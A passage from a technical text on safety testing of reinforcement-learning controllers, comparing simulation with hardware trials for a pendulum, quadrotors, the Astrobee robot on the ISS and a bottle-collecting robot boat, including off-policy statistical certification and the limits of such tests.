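The tests also need to force the backup to act, because a low intervention rate is no evidence that the backup works. In a further simulation with a quadrotor moving in three dimensions, the backup controller never intervened, even when the mass changed by 30 per cent. Yet Haroon and colleagues had calculated that this backup would be unstable at its own shortest holding time. They kept the setting to see how the policy behaved without a valid certificate.

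### The case for relying on simulation

Simulation has advantages over hardware for safety testing. A few dozen physical runs cover very few of the states a controller might encounter. Many of those states, such as a pendulum passing upright at high speed with the arm off centre, are hard to set up by hand. A simulator can start from any of them and repeat a run exactly.

Hardware tests are also impractical for measuring very rare failures. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a pendulum controller fails less than once in a million runs would take about three million runs without a failure. At 30 seconds each, that is almost three years of continuous operation, and the motor would wear out long before the end. A computer can simulate that many runs much faster. Failures on hardware can be expensive too, as the crashed quadrotors show.

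This is a good reason to search for failures in simulation first, as Xu and Tran could have done with their linear-trained policy. But even a million simulated runs only measure how often the controller fails in the simulator, and every run shares the simulator's errors.

Hardware runs mainly test whether the simulator describes the machine. A few runs can show clearly that it does not, even though they cannot measure a one-in-a-million failure rate. At 100 readings per second, a 20-second recording contains 2,000 steps, and the engineer can compare the measured change at each step with the range that the models in P predict. Repeated changes outside that range show that P is too narrow, even if the pendulum never falls. Simulation can help choose the runs by finding the starting states from which the policy comes closest to breaking a limit.

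The risk of damage remains, but some real data comes without it. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, describe a way to test a new policy using only recordings of an older, safe controller on the real machine. The method relies on the identity

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \left(\prod_{i \le t}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_i \mid s_i)}\right) c_t\right]$$

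where π(a | s) is the probability that a policy chooses command a in state s. Costs count for more if they followed commands that the new policy is more likely to choose. The test calculates an upper confidence limit for this weighted average and approves the new policy once the limit falls below the permitted cost. The confidence limit remains valid however often the engineer checks it as data comes in. A poor simulator tends to produce policies that need more data to pass, but it doesn't weaken the guarantee.

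Their scheme also accounts for repeated testing. If the total permitted chance of ever approving an unsafe policy is 5 per cent, the simplest version allots 2.5 per cent to the first test, 0.83 per cent to the second, and so on, so that the sum never exceeds 5 per cent. Statistical verification in simulation could use the same method when training and testing alternate.

Using the method on a pendulum would be difficult. An ordinary PD or LQR controller always gives the same command in the same state, so the recordings contain no information about other commands unless the engineer adds random variation. The weights can also grow so large that one recording dominates the average. If the new policy is 10 per cent more likely to choose each recorded command, the weight after 100 steps is almost 14,000. Tangri and Calliess keep the new policy close to the old one and cap the weights, but the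 cap can make the estimated cost too low. Their guarantee covers only the average cost, so it does not rule out an occasional fall. They tested the method on three benchmarks with deliberately inaccurate simulators.

### Beyond the pendulum

Astrobee is a cube-shaped robot, 30 cm across, that flies inside the International Space Station using electric fans. In *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment*, Stewart, Chapin and colleagues (2025) trained a policy with PPO to replace the robot's usual motion controller. During training, they gradually increased the distance to the target and the variation in the robot's mass, because they didn't know whether it would carry equipment in orbit.

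In 92 per cent of simulated attempts, the policy brought the robot to a stop within 10 cm and 20 degrees of its target. Stewart and colleagues then checked the policy in a second simulator with NASA's own software before testing it on the ground. In the ground test, the robot floated on air over a granite table, so it could slide and turn but not move up or down. It undocked successfully with and without a robotic arm attached. On the station, the robot used the policy to undock, turn, move and dock again. When undocking, it stopped short of the intended half metre but within the tolerance.

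This sequence is a sensible way to test a machine that is expensive to damage, and the ground test checked a plausible error, the extra mass of the arm. But there were too few flights to confirm the simulated success rate. A policy that succeeds 70 per cent of the time would still complete five manoeuvres in a row about one time in six. Stewart and colleagues believe their other simulated results would also have held up in orbit if there had been time to test them. One of those policies had a higher simulated success rate, 95 per cent, but the quadrotor crashes show why that is not enough to assume it would have flown well.

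*Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* reports a larger comparison, in which a robot boat completed 210 simulated trials and 210 matching trials on the water, covering 14 test conditions with 15 targets each. The most damaging error was in the motors. A microcontroller on the boat limits how fast the thrust can change, so switching from full reverse to full forward takes up to about two seconds. One policy had trained without this limit.

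| Policy and condition | Success in simulation | Success on the water |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the limit | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Trained with the limit, 0.1 s position delay | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Trained without the limit | 14 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Trained without the limit, 0.1 s position delay | 10 of 15 | 9 of 15 |

On the water, the policy trained with the limit succeeded in all 30 of these trials, and the policy trained without it succeeded in 20. A difference this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times, but the experiment tested only one policy of each kind. In the test simulator, which included the limit, the policy trained without it already did about ten times as much unnecessary turning as the other. The problem was visible in simulation because the experimenters had found the limit by probing the signals to the motor controllers.

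Some lessons from the pendulum therefore carry over to the boat. An error in the motor model can ruin an otherwise good policy, and a delay that is harmless by itself can make another error worse. The pendulum's numerical results do not carry over, because the machines tolerate different delays. The boat's camera system takes about 250 ms to locate a bottle, but the boat can correct for this because it knows its own motion and the bottle drifts slowly. In the same time, an uncorrected tilt on the Quanser pendulum would grow about 30-fold. Astrobee doesn't topple when its controller responds late, so it too should tolerate delays that would make a pendulum fall.

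In five trials with the real camera, the boat collected 35 of 40 bottles by itself, and an operator steered it to the other five after they had drifted out of the search area. The main problems were outside the steering policy. The program that chose the next target lost track of bottles once they left the camera's view, and the camera missed some bottles because of sun glare or distance. A pendulum experiment cannot expose failures of vision or of choosing what to do next, because an encoder gives the pendulum's angle wherever the pendulum is.

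A pendulum also swings without touching anything. Robots that grip, walk or push must handle contact forces, which appear suddenly and depend on the shape and surface of objects. Domain randomization of a pendulum's mass and length provides no evidence about these forces.

People are the largest omission from these tests. A person near a robot may step into its path or react to its movements, and no fixed set of disturbances represents this well. The boat's policy cannot avoid obstacles, and its trials took place in areas without any. Its good results with added weight and weak motors are therefore not evidence that it would be safe near swimmers.
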